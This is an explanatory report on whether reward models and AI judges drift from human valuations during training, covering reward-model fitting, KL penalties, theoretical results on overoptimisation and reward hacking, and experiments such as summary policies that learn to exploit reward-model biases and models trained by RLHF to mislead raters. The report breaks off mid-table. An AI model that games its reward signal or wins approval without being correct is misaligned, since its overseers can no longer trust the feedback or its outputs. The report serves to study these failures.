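# Whether AI systems' estimates of value drift away from human valuations during training

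## What is compared: learned estimates of value and human valuations

Developers train AI models to estimate how much people value things such as answers to users' requests, summaries, research ideas and questions to investigate. A value estimate is the score or ranking such a model gives, and a human valuation is the rating, ranking or choice people make about the same thing. Developers use estimates in place of human valuations largely because asking people is slow and expensive. To train a model that summarises Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gathered about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries, which took thousands of hours of paid work. Each of their main training runs then generated a million summaries, and a learned model scored every one.

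Developers use such estimates to steer further training or to choose which proposals to pursue. If the estimates move away from what people value during training, the training pushes in the wrong direction, and developers cannot detect this from the training score alone. Whether this happens is an empirical question, but the answer depends a good deal on which estimates and which human valuations one compares.

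### From comparisons to a score

Developers usually start with a language model that has learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it to imitate example answers, so that it responds to requests instead of merely continuing them. In the next step described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They then train the model that writes the answers, called the policy, to get high scores from the reward model.

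A formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the choices to the numbers. Every answer has a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the probability that a person picks A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. During fitting, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. Training then moves the two scores slightly further apart if the person picked A, or closer together by a larger amount if they picked B.

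The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the 73% unchanged, and a score of 2 has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that one should test a reward model on comparisons it has not seen, on its calibration and on the behaviour it leads to, and not read its raw score as an absolute measure of worth. The formula also allows each answer only one score. If half the population strongly prefers blunt advice and the other half strongly prefers gentle advice, the best fit is a difference of zero, the same as for two answers that nobody can tell apart.

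Preference optimisation, which means training a policy on human preferences, takes several forms. In one, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes answers that scored better than expected more likely, in steps of limited size. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model. They measure this distance by KL divergence, the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. If the starting model chose between two answers at 50:50 and the new policy chooses at 90:10, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. If nothing has changed, it is zero. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy exploring and keeps its outputs close to the kind the reward model was trained on. Experimenters also use KL divergence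 to measure how much optimisation has taken place.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. It takes the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, and raises this ratio for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The logarithm of the ratio, times a constant, serves as the reward, so DPO still estimates value. Because the same parameters determine both this estimate and the policy, changing one changes the other.

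Developers can also use a large language model (LLM) as a judge. The LLM judge receives instructions, a question and one or more answers, and returns a grade or a choice. According to Lambert, LLM judges tend to do worse than dedicated reward models on benchmarks built to test reward models, though setting them up is much cheaper than collecting new human preferences.

### Four kinds of divergence

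Writers describe estimates as "diverging" from human values in at least four situations, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

Sometimes an estimate of value disagrees with human valuations from the start, and the disagreement doesn't change. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits. When the edits made a summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time because the model was biased towards longer summaries. One test on a fixed set of examples is enough to find such an error, but it can't show whether the error grows.

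In overoptimisation, the reward model stays fixed while training moves the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores inaccurately. In the experiments, the proxy reward is the learned score being optimised, and the gold reward is the score treated as the truth. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. It appeared in the 2020 summarisation study, where human ratings served as the truth. Lambert distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task. In overoptimisation, the policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, but that reward was never quite the right target. The reward model can keep its full accuracy on its old test set throughout, because that set contains none of the outputs that the policy has moved to.

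Value drift is a change in the values a model itself expresses. A researcher can detect it by putting the same questions to two checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different moments in its training. The later copy might rank honesty against kindness differently, or take another side on a political question. This difference shows that the model's expressed values have changed, but not that they have moved away from people's, since a model may well drift towards the views of its users. To show that they have moved away, the researcher must compare the model with people at both checkpoints.

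Judge drift is a loss of agreement between an automated judge and the people it stands in for, as the judge or the cases it sees change. A company may replace the model behind an LLM judge with a newer version. The judge may also stay the same while the material it rates changes, as happened with ROUGE, a formula that scores a summary by how much its wording overlaps with a reference text. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with their human labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from supervised models, but on only about 50%, the level of chance, when the summaries came from the policy trained on human feedback. Those summaries had improved in ways that word overlap does not measure. This differs from overoptimisation because nobody had optimised the policy against ROUGE.

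Human valuations can change too. Lambert notes that preferences shift with experience, even while someone labels many examples in a row, whereas reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward. Stiennon and colleagues worried about "labeler drift", so they included comparisons between a supervised model's summaries and reference summaries in most batches of work. A change in the preference rate would have revealed a change in the labelers, but the rate stayed roughly constant, within noise. Without such a check, researchers who find a widening gap between a score and human valuations cannot tell which of the two has changed.

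### What human disagreement does to the measurement

Detecting any of this requires a measure of agreement with people, who often disagree with each other. The common measure is pairwise agreement, the share of pairs on which two judges pick the same item, where chance is 50%. On one set of summaries, the researchers in the 2020 study agreed with each other 73% of the time, give or take four points. Agreement is no better when people give absolute grades. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) describes a project in which annotators graded Korean answers from 1 to 5 with a detailed rubric, a model answer and half an hour of training. Two annotators gave the same grade in 52.2% of cases, grades one point apart in 30.7%, and grades further apart in the remaining 17.1%.

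A model's score should be compared with both chance and the rate at which experts agree with each other. Suppose that two experts, drawn at random from a panel, pick the same research idea in 75% of pairs, and that a model picks the same idea as an expert in 60%. Chance agreement is 50%, so the model has covered 10 of the 25 points between chance and expert agreement, or 40%. Dividing 60 by 75 gives 80%, which overstates the model's performance because it ignores chance agreement. The 40% of pairs on which the model and the expert disagree should not all be counted as the model's errors, since two experts disagree on a quarter of pairs. If the study used only 100 pairs, the standard error of the 60% would be about five points, and the study could barely distinguish the model's performance from chance.

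A score of 75% would mean that the model predicts an expert's choice as well as another expert does. Whether a model could score higher depends on why the experts differ. If every pair has an answer on which the panel would settle, and each expert independently finds it about 85% of the time, two experts agree on roughly 75% of pairs (0.85² + 0.15²), but a model that always found the answer would agree with a single expert on 85%. If instead half the pairs are obvious and the other half are toss-ups, no model could score above 75%. The panel may also consist of two schools of equal size that agree on half the pairs and take opposite sides on the rest. A model that copies one school entirely would then average 75%, the same as a typical expert, even though it takes that school's side in every dispute.

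For summaries, there is some evidence on which of these is closest to the truth. Researchers in the 2020 study agreed with each other about 95% of the time after discussing the comparisons. Single labelers matched the researchers in 72% of cases, and the majority choice of three labelers matched them in 77%. If the disagreements had been pure toss-ups, pooling would not have helped. Slips and oversights probably explain a good part of them, although colleagues who discuss a case may also just give way to one another. The explanation could be quite different for more subjective material. *ACORN* (2024), a study of how people and models rate explanations, treats some of the variation between raters as real diversity of opinion. It replaces one randomly chosen human rater with an LLM and measures how the group's agreement changes. A fall indicates that the LLM departs from human judgement, and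 no change indicates that it fits within the human range. A rise is not clearly a good result, because it means that the LLM leans towards the majority.

Other studies report how well humans agree with each other alongside how well the model agrees with them. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates an upper bound on model performance from the average correlation between single raters and the pooled answers of all raters, and warns that a model may exceed this estimate. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports that its LLM judge agreed with six human annotators on 86.7% of 180 labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, 75% agreement gives a kappa of 0.5 and 60% gives 0.2. The judge's 0.71 is meaningful only in comparison with the human annotators' kappa with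 each other, which was within 0.05 of it.

Any claim about change over time has to account for how hard the items are to judge. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items. On a two-way version of the task, an LLM judge matched the winning human label 75.5% of the time where only two of the five had agreed, and 93% of the time where all five had. In the 2020 study, the researchers also agreed with each other least, at about 65%, on pairs of summaries from a single optimised policy. So as training makes outputs more alike, a judge's agreement with people can drop even if neither the judge nor anyone's values have changed. To compare early and late training fairly, researchers need to measure human–human agreement afresh at both stages.

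### Who is right when they differ

Even a perfect measure of agreement between a system's valuations and human ones would not show which are correct. That requires an outcome check, a later fact that can show whether a valuation was correct. Go has such a check. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that the objective of winning is clear, even though it is hard to reach. If a program gives a high rating to a move that every professional dismisses, and goes on to win games with it, the professionals were mistaken. In such a case, departing from human valuations may be what we want the system to do.

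For much of what language models do, no fact independent of human judgment determines how good an output is. Sun and van der Schaar list helpfulness, harmlessness and the quality of a summary among the properties that are hard to express as a reward, so developers have to learn a reward from human data. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, asks which is better, and contrasts this with asking who is president of the United States. If readers prefer one poem and a reward model scores the other higher, the reward model is in error, because human valuation is the standard here and no later event will prove the model right.

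An exception arises when people would change their minds on reflection. For example, a reader who likes a fluent summary may withdraw their approval on learning that it contains an invented fact. A reward model that had scored the summary low was then closer to the reader's considered view than the reader's first choice was. But this exception could excuse any departure if it were enough to assert that people would change their minds. The claim should be tested by showing people what they missed and asking them again. If they stand by their choice, the departure counts against the model. It also matters who is asked. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgement, but wrote that this would probably be inappropriate for tasks where people disagree about the right behaviour, which members of the affected groups should help to define.

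Many valuations fall between the Go and goldfish examples. Rule-based rewards in mathematics and coding come close to an outcome check, though a rule that compares final answers can accept a faulty argument. An experiment can show whether the effect that a research idea predicts exists, but people must still judge whether the effect was worth looking for. If a laboratory uses value estimates to choose which ideas to test, the low-scoring ideas are never tested, so errors in their scores go undetected.

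## What theory predicts when a learned estimate is optimised

A reward model can rank nearly all of a policy's outputs correctly and still lead the policy to bad ones. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example in which a language model has three possible answers to a prompt. Before optimisation, it gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true quality, which Gans defines as the probability that an answer is acceptable, is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Their learned scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because the reward model puts a weight of 60% on true quality and 40% on an irrelevant feature that is strongest in the third answer. The worst answer therefore has the highest score, though only by 0.02, and the language model rarely produces it before optimisation.

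An ordinary test would reveal little of the problem. In about 92% of pairs of different answers sampled from the language model, the better answer has the higher score, and the correlation between score and quality is 0.88.

Developers then train the policy to earn a high average score, minus a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the starting model. The best policy by this standard multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(b × score) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here b is 1 divided by the strength of the penalty, so a larger b means harder optimisation. Gans gives the average quality at the start, 0.743, and the value it approaches as b grows without limit, 0.4. The other averages in the table, like the 92% and the 0.88, are this report's own calculations from his numbers.

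| b | Share of third answer | KL divergence | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 29 | 7% | 0.60 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.70 | 0.622 | 0.850 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 200 | 69% | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| no limit | 100% | 3.91 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Quality peaks near b = 29 and falls below its starting value after about b = 121, while the average score rises throughout.

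The reweighting multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(b × the difference in their scores). The scores correctly rank the first answer above the second by 0.14, so at b = 10 the odds of the first over the second have quadrupled. They wrongly rank the third answer above the first, but only by 0.02, so at b = 10 the odds of the third over the first have risen by just 22%. By b = 50 the second answer has almost disappeared, and ranking it correctly brings no further improvement. The odds of the third answer over the first keep rising, and at b = 200 they are 55 times their original value.

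In general, the derivative of average quality with respect to b is the covariance between score and quality among the current policy's answers. Harder optimisation therefore improves average quality while the two are positively correlated in those answers, and reduces it once they become negatively correlated. This means the score's accuracy on the starting model's answers predicts only how average quality changes at the start of optimisation.

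Pairwise agreement can fall long before the policy becomes worse than the starting model. At b = 50, the reward model correctly ranks fewer than 1% of pairs of different answers from the policy, because nearly all such pairs now consist of the first and third answers, which it ranks in the wrong order. Average quality is still 0.85, well above the initial 0.743. Low agreement on fresh outputs is a sign that further optimisation will do harm, but it is a poor measure of how much harm has already occurred.

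The example illustrates Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The law is a rule of thumb and does not specify how much one can gain by optimising a measure before it fails, or whether it has to fail at all.

### A ceiling on the gain

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain from two quantities that developers control, the amount of preference data and the distance the policy may move. In their model, there is a large universe of possible answers, and the true reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer admissible with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs of answers, without knowing in advance which answers the prompt will admit. The starting policy chooses without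 any information about the rewards. The optimised policy uses the comparisons, but its KL divergence from the starting policy may not exceed K. The gain, which is the amount by which average true reward exceeds the starting average, then satisfies

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where the logarithm is natural. Suppose that σ is 1, p is 0.01 and M is 300,000. Then log(1 + 2pM) is about 8.7, and the gain cannot exceed 4.17 standard deviations however far the policy moves. With a KL budget of 2, the limit is 2 standard deviations. Doubling the comparisons to 600,000 raises the limit set by the data from 4.17 to only 4.33.

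The proof bounds the gain in two ways, and the smaller bound applies. The first half concerns the KL budget. By a standard inequality of information theory, the average of any function f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old policy. Aouad and colleagues take f to be t times the reward's excess over its mean, where t is any positive number. Because the old policy chooses without information and the rewards follow a normal distribution, the second term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

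gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives the bound σ√(2K).

The second half concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others. A policy that picks an answer outside the comparisons earns the average reward in expectation, so any gain must come from admissible answers that annotators compared. On average there are at most 2pM of these, and the policy can do no better than pick the best one. The largest of N draws from a normal distribution grows slowly with N, roughly as σ√(2 log N). The same choice of t, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, completes the proof.

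Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes close to the upper limit, in which about √(2M) answers are all compared with one another. The policy then takes a random subset of up to e^K admissible answers and picks the highest-ranked one. When both budgets are large, this comes within a factor of √2 of the limit, even if the annotators' choices have the noise described by the Bradley–Terry model.

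The bound caps the gain but does not by itself imply a decline. Aouad and colleagues warn that a KL budget that grows faster than log(pM) risks overoptimisation, but their formula is flat beyond that point. Their construction uses a proxy that cannot cause a decline, because it scores each answer by its expected true reward given all the comparisons. The expected score of any policy then equals its expected true reward, so raising one raises the other. A decline therefore requires scores that differ from this expected reward, as a trained neural network's scores presumably do.

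To test the formula, the researchers replaced human annotators with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, treating its scores as the gold reward. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. A language model generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers applied best-of-n selection, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and recorded the largest gain in gold reward that any n achieved. In a second version, they reweighted the answers by exp(b × score), as in the example above.

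With error-free labels, a straight line in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variance in the peak gain. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the error-free ones, it explained 95% to 96%. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse, explaining 57% and 80% for the smallest proxy with error-free labels. Plain log M was harder to rule out. For the same proxy it explained 99.0%, against 99.2% for √log M, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better. The two formulas are hard to distinguish because each fit used ten proxies and √log M rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 over the range of M. For the two larger proxies with error-free labels, however, statistical tests favoured √log M. Strongly diminishing returns on preference data look well supported, but the exact formula less so. The experiments involved no human raters, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing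 answers instead of training a policy.

### When a proxy can do harm at all

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, take a stricter approach and look for proxies whose increase can never reduce the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite order, and unhackable if no such pair exists.

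Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen omits a third of what the owner wants. It is still unhackable, because whenever it ranks one set of rooms above another, the higher-ranked set is worth at least as much to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner.

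The safe proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. For example, one policy might clean the attic half the time and do nothing else, while another cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, with values of 0.5 and 0.4, even though the true values are 0.5 and 1.4.

The first theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. It applies when the available policies include a continuous region, where one can adjust every action probability slightly in any direction. Two rewards can then be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Each reward therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of these frequencies, and for any two different directions, some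 small step raises the value under one reward and lowers it under the other. The result still holds if we consider only policies that already score well on the proxy, since those also include a continuous region.

For a finite list of policies, a second theorem guarantees a safe proxy that is not a copy of the true reward, provided the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition to correct the original theorem. With just two policies, for example, any proxy that distinguishes them either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it.

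Read literally, the first theorem implies that nearly every learned reward is hackable. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers should treat such rewards as aids in finding a policy, and check the policy itself before deploying it. But they also say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Their definition counts any disagreement between proxy and true reward, including disagreement over policies with low proxy reward and high true reward that optimisation would be unlikely to reach. Predicting an actual decline in true reward requires knowing which policies optimisation passes through.

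### The path and the shape of the curve

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to study the path a policy takes as it is optimised for a proxy reward. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, because no frequency can be negative. Inside the solid, a step in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can only move along it. If the proxy and the true reward point in opposite directions along that face, the true reward starts to fall.

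In the three-answer example, the solid is a triangle with one answer at each corner. Optimisation first moves the policy towards the edge where the second answer has zero probability. Along that edge, the score increases towards the third answer and quality increases towards the first.

The geometry also yields a rule for when to stop optimising. In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented a decline in every case. But the rule is conservative, and following it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment.

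How soon a policy counts as having gone wrong depends on the definition. If overoptimisation begins as soon as quality starts to fall, it begins at about b = 29 in the three-answer example. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy has lower true reward than the base policy, which happens only at about b = 121. Both definitions are reasonable, but a study that uses the second will report fewer failures from the same curves.

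*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf et al., 2025) analyses methods that choose among a fixed model's outputs, such as best-of-n. It says that for a broad class of these methods, true reward inevitably rises and then declines. But this result holds only under certain conditions. According to the summary of the paper's results in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall first and then rise.

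The three-answer example can produce all four curves if the reward model's scores stay fixed and the other numbers change. With the original numbers, average quality rises and then falls. If the third answer's quality is 0.95 instead of 0.4, average quality rises throughout, because scores and quality now rank the answers in the same order. If the third answer's quality stays at 0.4 but all three answers start out equally likely, average quality starts at 0.63 and immediately falls towards 0.4. If the first answer's quality is 0.4 and the third's is 0.9, with the original starting probabilities, average quality falls from 0.51 to about 0.44 and then climbs towards 0.9.

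Wahi finds a similar contrast with five possible outputs and best-of-n selection. When the scorer overrates two rare, poor outputs, average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 as n grows, then falls towards 0.10. When the largest error is on the most common output, true reward falls from the start. The effect of optimisation therefore depends as much on how often the starting policy produces the misjudged outputs as on the size of the errors.

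The effect of a proxy's errors on optimisation depends on how they vary between outputs, so large errors can be harmless. Wahi's simplest counterexample is a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. If the constant is 100, the proxy scores every output wrongly but ranks them all correctly, so best-of-n selection under it cannot systematically reduce true reward. The same holds for the KL-penalised policy, because adding 100 to every score multiplies all the weights exp(b × score) by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalised.

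### Rare and extreme errors

A KL penalty also limits the damage when the errors are bounded. Let W be the width of the range of the errors, and let K be the KL divergence from the starting policy. Then the gap between average score and average true reward can change by at most W√(K/2). Wahi derives this elementary bound from the largest possible shift in probability. In the three-answer example, the errors run from −0.28 to 0.24, so W is 0.52. At b = 200 the bound is 0.56 but the gap has changed by only 0.27, so the bound is loose. It rules out a large new discrepancy at a small KL divergence, but it does not guarantee any improvement.

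That protection can disappear when the errors have no useful limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned score as true utility plus an error, and ask how often extreme scores occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a level t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

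When scores have a heavy tail, a policy can reach a high average score with very little KL divergence from the starting policy. Suppose that under the starting policy the probability of a score above t is 1/t³, so scores above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds at least about 1 to the average score, at a KL divergence of about 0.013. Raising the probability of scores above a million to one in a million also adds at least about 1, at a KL divergence of only about 0.00003. With a light tail, where the probability of a score above t is e^(−t), either change would require a KL divergence of about 1.

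Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches that score within that limit. If true utility is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change it, so the score can become enormous while true utility stays about where it began. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart". They prove only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. They think training would more likely make both the score and the KL divergence large. In catastrophic Goodhart, the policy ends up no better than the starting model, whereas in the three-answer example it ends up worse.

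The opposite result holds when error and true utility are independent and both light-tailed. If true utility has no upper limit, it then grows without limit as the developer relaxes the KL penalty. For example, if error and utility are normally distributed with the same spread, an output that scores 6 above average has, on average, a true utility 3 above average. Half of the apparent gain is error, but selecting more strongly for the score still increases true utility.

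This result requires the scorer's error to be independent of utility, a condition that is easy to break. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which utility follows a standard normal distribution and the scorer makes no error on outputs whose utility is above 1 or below −1. For outputs in between, the error averages zero but has a variance of 4. The scorer is unbiased at every level of utility, and its errors are light-tailed. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling outputs with large positive errors, because the best outputs are scored at their true utility. As the threshold for selection rises, the average utility of the selected outputs returns to zero.

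### How real errors are distributed

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two openly available reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores for the chat model's text looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for sequences that the larger reward model scored highly. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 from the chat model and gained only 0.026 in average score, whereas a heavy tail would allow a large gain at a small divergence. However, one random-token test was ambiguous, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences. The study also measured scores rather than errors, so the tail of the errors can only be inferred.

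Kwa and colleagues' result implies that true utility should keep rising when errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found in 2023 that gold reward declines after enough optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and utility are not independent, so the features that earn an undeserved score also tend to make an output worse. The third answer in Gans's example has this property, and so would a reward model that overrates padding or confident but unsupported claims. The theorems do not establish how common such features are, or how far a policy must move before they dominate its output.

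Ordinary test sets are poorly suited to finding rare answers that a reward model overrates. Suppose the starting model gives a badly overrated answer once in a million attempts. A policy that gives this answer half the time has a KL divergence of only about 6.2 from the starting model, less than the 8.0 that corresponds to the largest best-of-n selection in the experiments of Aouad and colleagues. A data set of about 130,000 outputs, the size of the one used by Stiennon and colleagues, would most likely not include the answer even once. To find such errors, researchers have to optimise a policy first and then have people judge its outputs.

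## Experiments in which people rated the optimised outputs

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against one reward model, optimising some much harder than others, and paid people to judge the summaries. People liked the summaries more as optimisation increased, up to a point, and then liked them less, while the reward model's average score kept rising. This is still the main evidence that overoptimisation occurs when human judgments are the standard.

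### Summaries people liked more, then less

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* used 123,169 Reddit posts whose writers had added their own summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors to compare pairs of summaries. Before seeing a post, each contractor wrote down what they took the two summaries to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post might miss. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.

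The researchers oversaw this work closely because in an earlier project, OpenAI's labellers had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and compared some of the summaries themselves. On summaries from a small supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

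Stiennon and colleagues fitted a reward model to the labelers' choices and trained policies against it with PPO, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Three of the runs used penalty coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, and their policies ended at KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 from the supervised model, respectively.

Labelers compared the reference summaries with summaries from policies optimised to different degrees. Under light optimisation, they chose the policy's summaries more often. Under stronger optimisation, their preference for the policy's summaries fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually a higher predicted preference went with a lower actual one. OpenAI reports that the best samples had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the reference summaries. Beyond that level, very few human-written summaries scored as high as the policy's.

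The most heavily optimised policy for which the researchers printed samples had a KL divergence of 250 from the supervised model. Since a summary has at most about 48 tokens, this policy gave each token it wrote about 180 times the probability that the supervised model did, on a geometric average. The researchers' two final policies had KL divergences of 14 and 18, which correspond to a factor of less than 1.5. The policy at 250 shows what can happen when a policy is optimised against a reward model with almost no constraint, and few developers would train one like it by accident.

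Its summaries are obviously bad. One, about a 28-year-old man who wants to take up gymnastics, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The others repeat much of the same wording, and all end with a plea containing "pls". Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

A separate test suggests where the pleas came from. The researchers took summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, whose writers are not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, the same size as the one in the optimisation experiment, scored the version with the unnecessary question higher about 66% of the time. About two-thirds of the posts in the full data set concern relationships, and many of those ask for advice, so the reward model had probably learned to associate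 a closing question with a good summary. That association often holds for ordinary summaries, but a policy can add a plea to every summary it writes.

The reward model's training data also contained few optimised summaries. The model was an earlier version, fitted to about 47,000 comparisons. Only about 2,600 of these included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and that policy's KL divergence was just 1.8. Some other summaries came from best-of-n selection, with KL divergences no higher than 3.2. The summaries from the policy with a KL divergence of 19, and far more so those from the policy at 250, were unlike anything in this training data.

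Stiennon and colleagues then had labelers compare summaries from the newer policies. More than two-thirds of the roughly 17,600 comparisons added for the final reward model included a summary from a PPO policy optimised against the earlier reward model. A 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with the final reward model reached a KL divergence of 18, and people preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model with ten times as many parameters. Fresh labels may well have postponed the decline, but the published PPO curve covers only the earlier reward model, so the delay can't be measured from it.

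Raters preferred the summaries from the larger final policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, to the reference summaries about 70% of the time. This fell to about 65% after adjusting for the policy's longer summaries, so some of the gain came from length. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, an open reproduction from 2024, also found that this kind of training produced large gains, and that the gains grew with model size. Its models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

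At this practical level of optimisation, the reward model still agreed with labelers about as often as they agreed with each other. On pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, the reward model agreed with labelers 70% of the time, and labelers agreed with each other 71% of the time. On pairs from the final policy of the same size, the figures were 62% and 60%, with an error of about six points on the 60%. Because agreement between labelers also fell, the reward model's lower agreement with them is no evidence that it had moved away from their judgments.

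The KL divergence at which quality peaks depends on the optimisation method. Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-n selection with up to 2,048 summaries, which corresponds to a KL divergence of only 6.6. When PPO and best-of-n reached the same average reward, labelers judged the summaries to be of similar quality, even though the PPO policy had moved further from the supervised model. A developer therefore can't apply a safe KL divergence from one method to the other. When the researchers used best-of-n to optimise ROUGE, a word-overlap formula, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models.

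Each policy on the PPO curve came from a separate run with its own penalty, so the curve does not show how a single model changes during training. The experiment also covers only one task, with texts short enough for a labeler to read in full, so people could see when a policy wrote nonsense.

### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied tasks in which errors are harder to see. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the kind of training described above. One task came from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already established the correct answer. The other task came from APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 unit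 tests (automatic checks of a program's output) per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

The researchers fine-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters on example answers and then optimised them with PPO. For QuALITY they tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of arguments about QuALITY questions and a more general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. APPS had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers designed a reward that imitated a hurried rater. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between two raters and higher than the 0.49 for actual correctness.

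For each task, people then judged the models' outputs on 250 problems before and after optimisation, without knowing which model had produced them. For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers could consult the passage and had three minutes per answer, while reading the whole passage at 250 words a minute would take about 15 minutes. For APPS, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Raters counted as approving an output if they were more than 50% confident that it was correct.

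| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
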